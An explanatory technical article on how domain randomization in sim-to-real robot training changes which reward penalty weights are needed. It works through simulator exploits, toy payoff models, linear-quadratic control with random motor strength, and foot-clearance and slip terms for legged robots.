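# How domain randomization changes which robot reward weights are needed

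## What do reward weights and domain randomization do in robot training?

In robot learning, a reward weight is a number that sets how much one part of a training score counts. Domain randomization means training a controller in many versions of a simulator, with friction, mass, delay or terrain drawn at random. Engineers use both to get a controller that still works when moved from the simulator to a physical robot, a step called sim-to-real transfer. They mostly set the two separately, but the two interact. Some parts of the score exist only because the simulated physics is wrong somewhere, and varying the physics may make those parts unnecessary. The variation may also produce slow or violent behaviour that calls for different weights.

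### Training in simulation and the weighted reward

The controller, or policy, is usually a neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Reinforcement learning trains it by trial and error. At each time step the policy receives the simulated robot's joint angles, velocities and tilt, and it outputs a command. The simulator computes what happens next, and a reward function turns the result into a number. After a batch of steps, a learning algorithm adjusts the network so that commands followed by a higher total reward become more likely. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran 4,096 simulated copies of the four-legged robot ANYmal at once. Their policy issued target joint positions 50 times a second, and training took under 20 minutes on one graphics card. Only the reward specifies what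 a walk should look like, so the policy learns whatever motion collects the most reward in that particular simulator.

For legged robots the reward is usually a weighted sum:

r = r_task − Σᵢ wᵢ cᵢ

Here r_task rewards the robot for doing its job, such as moving at the commanded speed. Each penalty term cᵢ measures something unwanted, and wᵢ is its reward weight. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, describe this linear form as the common approach. They know of no general rules for choosing the terms and call balancing task reward against penalties laborious.

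The reward that Rudin and colleagues published is a few years old, but it is a fair illustration because much later work builds on their code. In the table, a plus sign marks a reward and a minus sign marks a penalty.

| Term | Quantity | Weight | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and sideways speed | φ(commanded minus actual velocity) | +1 | Follow the command |
| Turning rate | φ(commanded minus actual rate) | +0.5 | Follow the command |
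| Vertical speed of the body | Squared | −4 | Avoid unwanted body motion |
| Roll and pitch rate | Squared | −0.05 | Avoid unwanted body motion |
| Joint motion | Squared accelerations plus squared velocities | −0.001 | Smoother, more natural motion |
| Joint torques | Squared | −0.00002 | Smoother, more natural motion |
| Action rate | Squared rate of change of target joint positions | −0.25 | Smoother, more natural motion |
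| Collisions | Number of knee, shank and foot-edge contacts | −0.001 | Smoother, more natural motion |
| Foot air time | Seconds each foot spends in the air, minus 0.5 | +2 | Longer, better-looking steps |

The function φ(x) is exp(−‖x‖²/0.25), so perfect tracking gives 1 and an error of 0.5 m/s gives about 0.37. Every weight is also multiplied by a factor for the length of the time step, which does not change the ratios between weights.

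The weights alone are a poor guide to which terms matter, because the terms measure quantities in different units. If each of ANYmal's twelve motors exerts 20 newton-metres, the squared torques add up to 4,800 and the penalty is 0.096. That cancels nearly a tenth of the best possible tracking reward, even though the torque weight is 50,000 times smaller than the speed-tracking weight. Partly for this reason, weights do not always carry over between robots. Rudin and colleagues kept theirs for an older ANYmal and for one with an arm on its back, but lowered the torque penalty for the Unitree A1, which weighs a quarter as much.

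### What the penalties are for

Whether randomization can replace a penalty depends more on the penalty's purpose than on its formula. Some penalties block simulator exploits, meaning behaviour that earns reward only because the simulated physics is wrong or unrealistically exact. Penalties on torque, mechanical power and hard impacts mostly protect the hardware or save energy. Others reflect a preference about style, since an engineer may not want a robot to walk with its belly near the floor. Some reward terms help the robot learn. When Rudin and colleagues moved to Cassie, a two-legged robot, they had to add a reward for standing on one foot before a walking gait appeared.

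Only the penalties that block simulator exploits are obvious candidates for replacement by randomization. High torque wears out a gearbox on any floor, and a simulator with no wear model does not account for this at any friction value. Preferences about how a gait looks also don't depend on the accuracy of the physics, although varied ground may happen to make an ugly gait fail.

In practice, reward terms are hard to sort by purpose because one term can serve several. Rudin and colleagues justify their penalty on joint acceleration as a way to produce natural-looking motion. Ha and colleagues list the same penalty among the design choices that help a policy transfer to hardware, because it suppresses jitter. It presumably also reduces strain on the motors. An experimenter who drops the term and finds that the robot still walks has learned about one of these purposes, but not necessarily the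 others.

### The reality gap, and an exploit

Exploits are possible because no simulator is a perfect copy of the world. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish two quantities that people often run together. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real environment. For the physics, they define it as the average dissimilarity between the next state that the simulator predicts and the next state that really follows, taken over situations the real robot meets. The performance gap belongs to a particular policy π:

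G_perf = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

where J is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. The sources of the reality gap include rigid simulated bodies where real ones flex, simplified contact, sagging battery voltage, wrong values for friction or mass, and the chopping of continuous time into steps. Aljalbout and colleagues hold that nobody can eliminate all of this and that nobody has to, so long as the policy tolerates the difference. They also warn that a policy which scores well by abusing modelling errors can be dangerous to the robot and to people near it.

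Because J counts the whole reward, including penalties, changing a weight changes the measured performance gap even if the robot moves the same way. Studies that compare different rewards therefore need a separate measure of performance, such as distance walked or the share of successful trials.

Ha and colleagues give a standard example of an exploit, in which a humanoid in the MuJoCo physics simulator is rewarded for moving forward. Training often produces a policy that flips the joints back and forth at high frequency, making the body glide instead of walk. Real actuators have limited bandwidth and cannot reproduce these commands accurately, so the policy is useless on hardware.

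The usual remedy is to penalize joint acceleration, the action rate, or both. An action-rate penalty adds up the squared change in the command from one step to the next. If a joint's target flips by 0.4 radians at every step, it accumulates 20 × 0.16 = 3.2 over 20 steps. A joint that sweeps smoothly through the same 0.4 radians over those 20 steps accumulates 20 × 0.0004 = 0.008, which is 400 times less. With a suitable weight, the penalty outweighs any reward gained by vibrating. However, it leaves the simulator's errors in place and also penalizes quick corrections that a real robot might need, which is a reason to remove it if another method can prevent the vibration.

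In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained a small quadruped called Minitaur with a reward of only two terms, the distance covered minus 0.008 times the energy spent, and they did not tune the weight. Policies trained in the unmodified simulator, where commands and sensor readings took effect instantly, tended to oscillate on the real robot. To address this, they made the simulator more accurate by measuring the robot's parts, improving the motor model and adding a realistic delay (work called system identification), and they also used domain randomization. Their reward never included a smoothness penalty, so their results don't show what removing one would have done.

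### Domain randomization

The now standard definition for robot control comes from Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*. Write μ for the list of the simulator's physical parameters and ρ for the distribution from which training draws them. The policy should maximize

J(π) = E_{μ∼ρ} [ E_{τ∼p(τ|π,μ)} [ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] ]

The inner expectation is the usual average of total reward over the runs τ that policy π produces in a simulator with parameters μ. The outer expectation averages this value over simulators. A fixed simulator is the special case in which ρ puts all its probability on a single μ. Because the objective is an average, a policy can score well overall despite doing badly in rare versions of the simulator, if it does well enough in the common ones.

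Substituting the weighted sum for r puts the weights wᵢ and the distribution ρ in the same expression. Changing ρ therefore changes the average reward a given behaviour earns, even if the weights stay the same.

For each parameter an engineer chooses a randomization range and decides how often to draw a new value. These are typical choices:

| What varies | Range | When it changes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
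| Mass of each link | 0.25 to 4 times default | Once per episode | Peng and colleagues |
| Joint damping | 0.2 to 20 times default | Once per episode | Peng and colleagues |
| Controller gains | 0.5 to 2 times default | Once per episode | Peng and colleagues |
| Ground friction | 0.5 to 1.25 | Once per simulated robot | Rudin and colleagues |
| Terrain | Steps of 5 to 20 cm, slopes up to 25° | At resets, harder as the robot improves | Rudin and colleagues |
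| Pushes | Up to 1 m/s in each horizontal direction | Every 10 seconds | Rudin and colleagues |
| Time between commands | 40 ms plus a random extra averaging 1 to 8 ms | Every step | Peng and colleagues |
| Sensor noise | 5% of each reading's usual spread | Every step | Peng and colleagues |

Quadruped projects often also randomize motor strength. *Robust Robot Walker* (2024) varies it between 0.9 and 1.1 times its nominal value, and varies friction from 0 to 2.

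The timing matters because a policy with memory can infer a value that stays constant. If the puck slides too far on the first push, the policy can push more gently on the next. It can't do this with noise that changes at every step, which it can only tolerate.

Researchers used the idea behind domain randomization before it had that name. In the mid-1990s, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey's *Noise and The Reality Gap* described evolving neural-network controllers for Khepera, a two-wheeled robot under 6 cm across. Artificial evolution took the place of reinforcement learning, and a fitness score took the place of the reward. In a simulator without noise, one controller evolved to turn exactly ninety degrees every time, which let it circle the arena forever with a high score. The real robot never turned exactly ninety degrees, and it drove into things. With noise at the level measured on the real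 robot, the match between simulated and real obstacle avoidance rose from 6.2 to 8 out of 10. Doubling the noise lowered it to 6.8. These are averages of five runs each, scored by eye by the experimenters, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Controllers can also exploit a simulator that is too random. One light-seeking controller from the doubled-noise runs needed the excess noise to drive forward at all, and it jittered almost on the spot in reality.

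The same experiments contain an early case of an environment replacing a reward term. An earlier fitness function had included a factor for keeping away from obstacles. Jakobi and colleagues dropped it, reasoning that a robot in a cluttered arena has to avoid obstacles anyway to drive fast and straight. They relied on clutter rather than random physics to replace the factor, and they reported no comparison with the factor left in.

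Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, turned the lesson into a method. The designer decides which features of the simulator a controller may rely on and varies everything else at random from trial to trial. A controller that depends on one of these randomized features performs unreliably and loses out in selection. The features that a controller may rely on also vary, but only enough to cover the modelling error. In *Running Across the Reality Gap*, Jakobi applied the method to an eight-legged robot with sixteen motors and warned that no reliable controller evolves if there is too much variation.

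The term "domain randomization" caught on with Tobin, Fong and colleagues' *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which randomized the textures, lighting and camera position in simulated images. They hoped that, with enough variety, the network would treat the real world as one more variation. A detector trained only on these images located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. It learned from labelled images rather than a reward, so there were no reward weights to choose.

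Peng and colleagues trained policies in simulation to push a puck to a target with a robot arm, randomizing 95 physics parameters. The reward was about the simplest possible, 0 when the puck was within 7 cm of the target and −1 otherwise. A policy without memory, trained in a fixed simulator, succeeded in none of 10 trials on the real arm. The same kind of network trained with randomization succeeded in 67% of 12 trials, and one with memory succeeded in 89% of 28 trials. The trials were few, but the reward was the same throughout, so the jump from zero is hard to attribute to anything but the randomization. The experiment cannot show that randomization replaced a penalty term, because the reward never had one.

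Tan and colleagues were among the first to use domain randomization on legged robots, and it has since become routine. Later work widened the ranges automatically (automatic domain randomization), but He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, find that choosing the ranges is still largely empirical. The same is true of reward weights, so engineers tune both by trial and error.

### Three meanings of "needed"

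Whether randomization changes which weights a robot needs depends on what "needed" means, and the literature uses the word loosely.

A reward term may be necessary for a robot to learn a behaviour at all, even in simulation. Cassie's reward for standing on one foot is an example. An ablation, which repeats training with one element removed, can show whether a term is necessary, and it doesn't require a physical robot.

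A reward penalty may be needed for transfer, meaning that a policy trained without it does well in simulation but fails on hardware. Testing this requires a physical robot. Testing whether randomization makes a difference also requires four training runs, with and without the penalty in both a fixed and a randomized simulator. Rudin and colleagues randomized friction, added sensor noise and pushed the robots in simulation, but the gaits often had faults such as a dragging leg until they tuned the reward weights. They had a policy fit for the real ANYmal only after this tuning. They did not report which weights made the difference, or whether an untuned policy would have failed on the robot or only looked bad.

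A reward term may also be needed to protect the robot. Without it, the policy transfers and does its job, but the motors run hot, the feet slam down or the battery drains early. A short demonstration can miss these problems, and detecting them takes measurements of torque and impact, or many hours of use.

Randomization can make some reward terms less necessary and others more so. It may remove the need for a penalty that served only to help the policy transfer to the real robot. It may also make the behaviour harder to learn, as Jakobi's warning about excessive variation suggests, so that a term that once only sped up training becomes indispensable. And a policy that must withstand slippery floors and sudden shoves may use more force, which would make the penalties that protect the motors more important.

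## Why can randomization replace a penalty?

Domain randomization can remove the incentive for a simulator exploit without a penalty, because the robot also trains in simulators where the exploit fails, which lowers the exploit's average reward. The review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) describes this effect as protection against overfitting, since the policy has to work in a whole set of environments rather than just one. A toy example shows how much randomization can reduce the penalty needed, and when it doesn't reduce it at all.

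### An exploit that fails in some simulators

Suppose that an honest gait earns a total reward of 6 in every version of the simulator. An exploit earns 10 where the simulated physics permits it and −5 where it doesn't, because the robot falls over. If the exploit works in a fraction p of the simulators, its average reward is

10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5

Let k be the penalty that the exploit incurs in each episode, and suppose the honest gait incurs none. The exploit stops paying once 15p − 5 − k is no more than 6, so the smallest sufficient penalty is

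k = max(0, 15p − 11)

In a fixed simulator where the exploit works, p is 1 and the penalty has to be 4. If the exploit fails in a fifth of the simulators, p is 0.8 and a penalty of 1 is enough. Once p falls below 11/15, or about 0.73, the honest gait earns more reward on average without any penalty.

The reward weight is k divided by the difference in the penalized quantity. The vibrating joint described earlier accumulated 3.2 units of squared command change over 20 steps, compared with 0.008 for the smooth one. If those 20 steps were the whole episode, the action-rate weight would have to be about 1.25 at p = 1 and 0.31 at p = 0.8.

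The randomization range sets p. Suppose the exploit needs a friction coefficient above 0.8. With friction drawn evenly from 0.5 to 1.25, the range Rudin and colleagues used, the exploit works in 60% of the simulators and no penalty is needed. If an engineer raises the lower end to 0.7, the exploit works in 82% of them and the needed penalty rises to about 1.3.

The needed penalty also depends on how badly the exploit fails, and exploits that fail mildly are harder to remove by randomization. If the exploit gains G over the honest gait where it works (here 4) and loses L where it fails (here 11), the needed penalty is max(0, pG − (1 − p)L), which reaches zero at p = L/(G + L). An exploit that still scores 4 where it fails has an L of only 2, so it beats the honest gait on average until it fails in two thirds of the simulators.

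The intended gait may not get a reward of 6 everywhere. If it gets only 3 where the exploit fails, perhaps because the floor there is slippery, then L is 8 and the exploit has the higher expected reward as long as p is above about 0.67.

### What a policy with memory can keep

So far the policy has had to commit to one behaviour for all simulators. When friction and mass stay constant for a whole episode, a policy with memory can instead try the exploit for a moment, and carry on with it only if it works. Without a penalty this earns

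10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p

on average, which beats the honest gait at any p above zero. To stop it, a penalty has to cancel the gain of 4 in the simulators where the exploit works. The needed penalty therefore stays at 4, even for an exploit that works in one simulator out of ten. Randomization can remove an exploit from a memoryless policy and leave it in a policy with memory.

This calculation assumes that testing whether the exploit works loses no reward, which may not be true in practice. If the test loses d points of reward in every episode, the policy with memory gains p(4 − k) − d over the honest gait, and a penalty of 4 − d/p is enough to deter it. With d = 0.4, the required penalty is 3.2 for an exploit that works in half the simulators and zero for one that works in a tenth. Randomization therefore still eliminates rare exploits when testing for them loses enough reward.

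*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) analyzes this kind of detection theoretically. It models training as a series of episodes, each in a simulator that is picked at random and not revealed to the policy. The proof uses a reference policy that, when the simulators are clearly distinguishable, first visits the situations that tell them apart, rules out candidates, and then acts optimally for the one that remains. The best policy under randomization cannot do much worse than this on average. Over an episode of H steps, the reward it loses compared with the best policy for the real environment grows no faster than log³H if the simulators are easy to tell apart, and roughly as √H if they are not. Without memory, the loss can grow in proportion to H.

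Chen and colleagues rightly present this as good for transfer, but it also means that a policy will use an exploit once it has identified a simulator where the exploit works. That may be harmless on the physical robot. If the real world resembles a simulator where the exploit fails, the policy tries it, then stops using it and walks normally. The penalty is then unnecessary for transfer, even though the policy still uses the exploit in some simulators.

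The real robot might respond to the first attempt much as an exploitable simulator would, and the policy would then keep using a trick that later fails. The attempt might also do damage. The theorems exclude damage by assuming that the system can get from any state to any other within a bounded expected number of steps. A robot that falls down a staircase while testing its grip violates this assumption. Chen and colleagues show that without it, the loss can again grow in proportion to H.

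Peng and colleagues trained one policy with memory and one without. The one with memory did better on the real arm, but we can't tell from success rates whether it also kept more exploits in simulation. The same question applies to any recurrent policy, including the one OpenAI trained with automatic domain randomization.

Memory gives no such advantage when the simulator redraws its parameters at every step. This is also the case where an exact formula relates randomization to the reward weight it can replace.

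### Random motor strength acts as a price on effort

Linear-quadratic control is the standard test problem of control theory. The state x is a single number, such as how far a robot leans from upright. A command u changes it according to

x′ = ax + bu

where a describes how the lean develops by itself and b is the strength of the motor. Each step costs qx² + ru², and the controller minimizes the total. Cost is negative reward, so r is a reward weight on a penalty for large commands.

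Let training redraw b at every step from a distribution with mean b̄ and variance σ². The lowest expected future cost from state x has the form Px², and P must satisfy

Px² = minᵤ { qx² + ru² + P·E[(ax + bu)²] }

The average of b² is b̄² + σ², so the expectation splits into two parts:

E[(ax + bu)²] = (ax + b̄u)² + σ²u²

Substituting this gives

Px² = minᵤ { qx² + (r + σ²P)u² + P(ax + b̄u)² }

This is the equation for a fixed simulator with motor strength b̄ and effort weight r + σ²P. The best command is u = −kx, with the gain

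k = ab̄P / (r + σ²P + b̄²P)

Putting that command back in gives the Riccati equation, which determines P:

P = q + a²P − a²b̄²P² / (r + σ²P + b̄²P)

If the fixed simulator's effort weight is r + σ²P, the same P solves its Riccati equation, so the two problems have the same optimal gain.

Suppose a = b̄ = q = 1 and r = 0, so the reward has no effort penalty. In a fixed simulator, the best gain is 1, which cancels any lean in a single step. With σ² = 0.25, the Riccati equation becomes P = 1 + 0.2P, so P = 1.25 and the best gain falls to 0.8. Adding an effort weight of 0.25 × 1.25 = 0.3125 in the fixed simulator gives exactly the same gain.

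An engineer who wants a gain of 0.8 can get it from either source or from a mixture. P is 1.25 in every such mixture, so the explicit weight still needed is

r = 0.3125 − 1.25σ²

The required penalty weight is 0.1875 at σ² = 0.1 and zero at σ² = 0.25. Above 0.25 it would have to be negative, because randomization alone makes the controller more cautious than the engineer wanted.

Starting from x = 1, the more cautious gain of 0.8 has an expected cost of 1.25 under randomization, against 1.33 for a gain of 1. In the fixed simulator, the gain of 1 has the lower cost, at 1 against 1.04. But if the motor has a constant strength other than 1, the cautious gain tolerates a larger error, remaining stable up to b = 2.5 rather than b = 2. Gravell, Mohajerin Esfahani and Summers (2019), in *Learning Robust Controllers for Linear Quadratic Systems with Multiplicative Noise*, prove that designing a controller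 for noise that changes at every step also makes it robust to some constant errors. Their guaranteed margin grows with the variance of the noise but is conservative. In this example it covers errors in b of about 0.31, much less than the controller tolerates.

Gravell and colleagues also give the formula for many states and motors. The optimal gain contains the matrix R + BᵀPB + Σⱼ βⱼBⱼᵀPBⱼ, where R holds the effort weights, each Bⱼ is a direction in which the effect of the motors varies, and βⱼ is the variance in that direction. The last sum is added to R, just as σ²P is added to r. Because this sum contains P, the effort weight equivalent to a given variance depends on P. A variance of 0.25 has the same effect as an effort weight of 0.31 when a = 1, but 0.45 when a = 1.5, where an uncorrected lean grows by half at each step.

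Randomizing a different parameter can have the opposite effect. If a varies with variance α and b is fixed, the extra term in the equation is αPx², which penalizes leaning rather than effort. With a mean of 1 for a, b = q = r = 1 and α = 0.25, the best gain rises from 0.62 to 0.69, so the controller pushes harder.

Randomization pushes a controller towards caution, but for some parameters the cautious choice is more force. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the effort weight is 1,000 times the weight on the state. Without control, the system's deviation is multiplied by a factor a at each step. The true a is 1.05, but the engineer's estimate is 1.01. The best gain for the estimated system is 0.042, which is too weak for the real one, so the deviation grows by about 0.8% per step. A controller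 that has to stabilize a whole range of values including 1.05 needs a gain above 0.05.

### The uncertainty threshold

Randomization of motor strength cannot go on buying caution forever. For a gain k, the average squared state is multiplied at each step by

E[(a − bk)²] = a² − 2ab̄k + (b̄² + σ²)k²

The gain k = ab̄/(b̄² + σ²) makes this as small as possible, and the minimum is

m = a²σ² / (b̄² + σ²)

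If m is 1 or more, no gain shrinks the expected squared state, and the total cost is infinite. Athans, Ku and Gershwin (1977) identified this limit in *The uncertainty threshold principle*. With a = 1.5 and b̄ = 1, the condition m < 1 becomes 2.25σ² < 1 + σ², so no controller has a finite cost once σ² reaches 0.8. With a = 1 there is no such limit, because m is below 1 at every variance.

The table shows the approach to the threshold, with b̄ = q = 1 and r = 0 throughout.

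| Variance of b | Gain, a = 1 | Equivalent effort weight, a = 1 | Gain, a = 1.5 | Equivalent effort weight, a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 1.20 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 1.2 | 0.88 | 9.5 |
| 0.79 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 0.84 | 113 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 1.4 | No solution | No solution |

Near the threshold, slightly widening the randomization range has the same effect as a very large change in the effort weight. The gain changes only slightly, because an unstable system needs a minimum amount of correction however heavily the reward penalizes effort.

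Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, so a good score does not by itself show that the motion is stable. *The Effects of Discounted Cost on the Uncertainty Threshold Principle* (Ku, Athans and Varaiya, 1977) shows that with a discount factor γ, an optimal controller exists as long as m is below 1/γ. With γ = 0.99 and a = 1.5, this raises the limit on σ² from 0.8 to about 0.815. Between these two values, an optimal controller exists and has a finite discounted cost, but the expected squared lean grows without bound.

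### When b stays the same for a whole episode

The neat formula depends on a fresh draw at every step. When training draws b once per episode, an error in motor strength repeats at every step and no longer averages out. With q = 1, r = 0 and a start at x = 1, a constant gain k costs

1 / (1 − (a − bk)²)

in a simulator of strength b, provided that a − bk lies between −1 and 1. Otherwise the cost is infinite. Training averages this over the values of b.

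Suppose that b is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, which gives the same mean of 1 and variance of 0.25 as before. With a = 1, the best constant gain is now about 0.88 instead of 0.8, so the controller is less cautious even though the variance is the same. A fixed simulator would need an effort weight of about 0.155 to produce that gain, half the earlier figure.

The breaking point also changes. With a = 1.5, a simulator is stable only if bk lies between 0.5 and 2.5, so one gain can stabilize every simulator only if the strongest motor is less than five times as strong as the weakest. For two equally likely values around a mean of 1, this means a variance below 0.44, not 0.8. The limit depends on the extremes of the range because, as Fujinami and colleagues note, the average cost is infinite if the controller fails to stabilize a set of simulators that has non-zero probability. In real robot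 training, episodes end and a fall loses only a finite number of points, so a policy can sacrifice a few hard simulators, unlike the linear-quadratic controller.

Memory removes much of the effect here too. If nothing else disturbs the system, a policy with memory can compute b after one step, since b = (x′ − ax)/u. With a = 1, the best policy is cautious only on the first step, where it uses a gain of 0.8. After that it uses 1/b, the ideal gain for the simulator it is in. Its expected cost is 1.2, compared with 1.29 for the best constant gain.

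In some cases the controller needs memory. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2026) considers x′ = ax + u, where a is either 1.1 or −1.1. No constant gain on the current state stabilizes both systems, because the gain would have to be within 1 of both values, which are 2.2 apart. The rule u = −0.21 × (the previous state) stabilizes both. No choice of effort weight makes a memoryless controller work here.

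Researchers have only recently proved that ordinary training methods can find the best controller in this setting. This is difficult because each sampled system has its own value of P. Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026), in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, show that one equation coupling all the systems replaces the usual Riccati update. They take shortened steps towards its solution to keep every system stable throughout. Cui and Braatz (2026), in *LQR for Systems with Probabilistic Parametric Uncertainties*, propose another gradient method for parameters that stay constant over time.

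*Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof that gradient descent converges to the best constant gain for the sampled systems, provided they are similar enough. In the paper's normalized units, the matrices of any two systems may differ by at most two millionths, and by less for systems that are harder to control. The guarantee doesn't extend to ranges that roboticists use, such as the factor of 16 by which Peng and colleagues varied the mass of a robot arm's links. Fujinami and colleagues call their bound a technical condition of the analysis, and gradient descent may well work far outside it.

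In all these papers, the effort weight is given and the problem is to find the best controller for it. None of them gives a counterpart to r + σ²P for parameters that stay fixed within an episode.

### Worst case and average

Domain randomization optimizes the average across simulators, whereas engineers who design for robustness often guard against the worst case. In the exploit example, optimizing the average makes the penalty unnecessary only if the exploit fails in more than 27% of the simulators. Under a worst-case objective, failure in any simulator (any p below 1) would make the exploit worth −5, so no penalty would be needed.

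For the worst case, there is a general theorem that robustness and a penalty are the same thing. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, start with a problem in which the rewards are uncertain. At each state, the true rewards may differ from the assumed ones by a vector of length at most αʳ. The worst-case value of a policy then equals its ordinary value with a penalty of

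αʳ‖πₛ‖

at each state s. Here πₛ is the list of probabilities with which the policy chooses each action, and ‖πₛ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four actions, ‖πₛ‖ is 1 if the policy always picks the same one and 0.5 if it picks all four equally often. The penalty discourages staking everything on one action.

If the dynamics are uncertain as well, by at most αᴾ, the penalty becomes

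(αʳ + αᴾγ‖v‖)‖πₛ‖

where γ is the discount factor and v lists the expected future rewards of all states. The new part grows with how much is at stake later on, much as σ²P grows with P. The equivalence also saves computing time. On a grid of 25 squares, Derman and colleagues evaluated a policy both ways and got the same values, in 54.8 seconds by searching for the worst case and in 0.02 seconds with the penalty.

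The result is less directly useful to roboticists than it sounds. It assumes a finite number of states and actions. Its worst case can differ in every state, as if friction could drop wherever that would reduce reward the most, whereas a real floor has roughly one friction value. The penalty also applies to action probabilities, not to torque or jitter. The theorem makes it plausible that uncertainty about physics can replace a penalty, but it doesn't show that a range of friction values can replace an action-rate penalty. Research relating robustness to regularization is also fairly new in reinforcement learning, although the connection is well established in statistical learning theory. The longer version, *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), lists only four other works on it in reinforcement learning.

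Optimizing a policy's average performance across simulators gives weaker protection than optimizing its worst case. Chen and colleagues show that if some policy loses at most C in each of M simulators, the policy with the best average may lose up to M × C in the one that matches reality, because it can concentrate its losses there. Jakobi had asked for controllers that were reliably fit in simulation, not just fit on average. In one of his experiments, where controllers steered a gantry robot towards a triangle and away from a square, the reliably fit ones were also extremely robust in reality.

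In return, averaging gives up less performance than designing for the worst case. Fujinami and colleagues compared three ways of designing a controller from N experiments on an unknown linear system. The first treats the estimated model as correct, the second designs for the worst model consistent with the data, and the third averages over models drawn from around the estimate. They proved that the excess cost of averaging shrinks in proportion to 1/N, at the best rate any method can achieve. Their bound for the worst-case method also shrinks as 1/N but is larger, and they conjecture that the method's actual excess cost is larger too. In simulations of a system with three states, the worst-case and averaging methods both found a stabilizing controller from fewer experiments than the method that treats the estimate as correct.

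To get this rate, Fujinami and colleagues narrow the distribution as data accumulates. In the motor example, careful system identification might cut σ² from 0.25 to 0.1, which would also reduce the implicit penalty on effort. This reduction doesn't matter if the penalty served only to guard against a wrong model, but if the engineer also relied on it to keep the motors cool, the reward needs an explicit effort weight.

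### Exploits and costs that randomization does not reach

Randomization can remove an exploit only if the exploit fails in some of the simulators. All versions of a simulator usually share the same contact model, rigid bodies and time step. An exploit that depends on one of these works in all of them, however many masses and friction coefficients vary, so p is 1 and the needed penalty is still 4. The humanoid that glides by vibrating its joints is a likely example, since it depends on motors that follow any command perfectly. Varying the floor or the robot's weight does little to stop it, but varying how the motors respond, for instance by adding a random delay, might.

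An engineer who knows about the faulty assumption can vary it or correct it. The theory offers little help with faulty assumptions that nobody has noticed. Chen and colleagues assume that the real environment is one of the simulators in the set, and Fujinami and colleagues assume that their distribution very probably covers the true system. Fujinami and colleagues think a key reason domain randomization works in practice is that it tolerates models with the wrong structure, but they leave explaining this tolerance to future work.

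Randomization doesn't address damage that the simulator leaves out, such as gearbox wear. Suppose that a stomping gait earns 7 in every simulator and the intended gait earns 6, but stomping does 3 points' worth of damage to the gearboxes. Stomping still scores 1 point higher in all the simulators, so the reward needs a penalty on stomping of at least 1, whatever the ranges are and whether or not the policy has memory. Widening the ranges would help only if stomping happened to fail on some of the new floors.

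The linear-quadratic example has the same problem, though it is less obvious. Random motor strength lowers the gain just as an effort weight does, so an engineer could drop the effort weight and see no change in the commands. But σ²P accounts for the risk that the motor responds unpredictably, while the effort weight accounts for heat in the windings, and the two penalties are equal only at one particular variance. If the engineer then also randomizes a, the controller pushes harder, and the cost no longer has a term that limits effort to protect the motor.

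## Does varied ground make foot penalties unnecessary?

Rough ground can replace a reward for lifting the feet, at least on a small four-legged robot at walking speed. The case for dropping slip penalties is weaker. Nobody has yet shown that a physical two-legged robot can do without foot terms altogether.

The foot terms measure different things. An air-time reward, such as the one Rudin and colleagues used, grows with the time each foot spends off the ground. A clearance reward depends on how high the foot rises as it swings forward. A slip penalty grows with the speed of a foot that is touching the ground.

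### Dragging and slipping

On a flat simulated floor with good grip, a robot can shuffle with its feet barely off the ground and still follow the commanded speed. Suppose this gait lifts the feet 3 cm, and each simulator contains a step with a height drawn uniformly from 0 to 4 cm. The gait clears the step in 75% of the simulators. With the payoffs from the earlier exploit example, the reward still needs a penalty of 0.25 on shuffling. If the step heights range up to 5 cm instead, the gait clears the step in only 60% of the simulators, and no penalty is needed.

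A robot that lifts its feet less than 5 cm would trip on every step that Rudin and colleagues used, since all of them were at least 5 cm high. They still kept the air-time reward to make the gait look better, because rough ground doesn't guarantee a good-looking gait.

Dragging a foot that carries a load N over a distance d takes work μNd, where μ is the friction coefficient. This work is proportional to μ, so randomizing friction around an unchanged mean leaves the average work the same. Randomization discourages dragging only if it raises the mean friction or if the higher-friction floors make the robot stumble.

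A planted foot slips when the horizontal force on it exceeds the friction coefficient μ times the vertical force. If a gait's horizontal force peaks at 0.3 times the vertical force, the foot slips only where μ is below 0.3. With friction drawn evenly from 0.05 to 4.5, that is 6% of the floors. Unless those slips end in falls, they hardly change the average reward, whereas a slip penalty lowers the reward at every slip. A very wide friction range can therefore be a poor substitute for a slip penalty, since most of the floors it adds have too much friction for the foot to slip.

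### Training without a clearance reward

Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, asked how far a simple reward can go if the ground is varied enough. They worked only in simulation, with a two-legged walker confined to a vertical plane, a quadruped and a humanoid. The quadruped's reward was

r = vₓ + 0.05n − 0.01‖u‖²

where vₓ is forward speed, n runs from 1 when the torso is upright to −1 when it is upside down, and u is the vector of motor torques. The other two bodies had similar rewards with a few posture or position terms, and none of the rewards had a clearance, air-time or slip term. The courses contained hurdles, gaps, platforms and walls, and the policies received height readings of the ground ahead. The planar walker learned to jump hurdles nearly as tall as itself.

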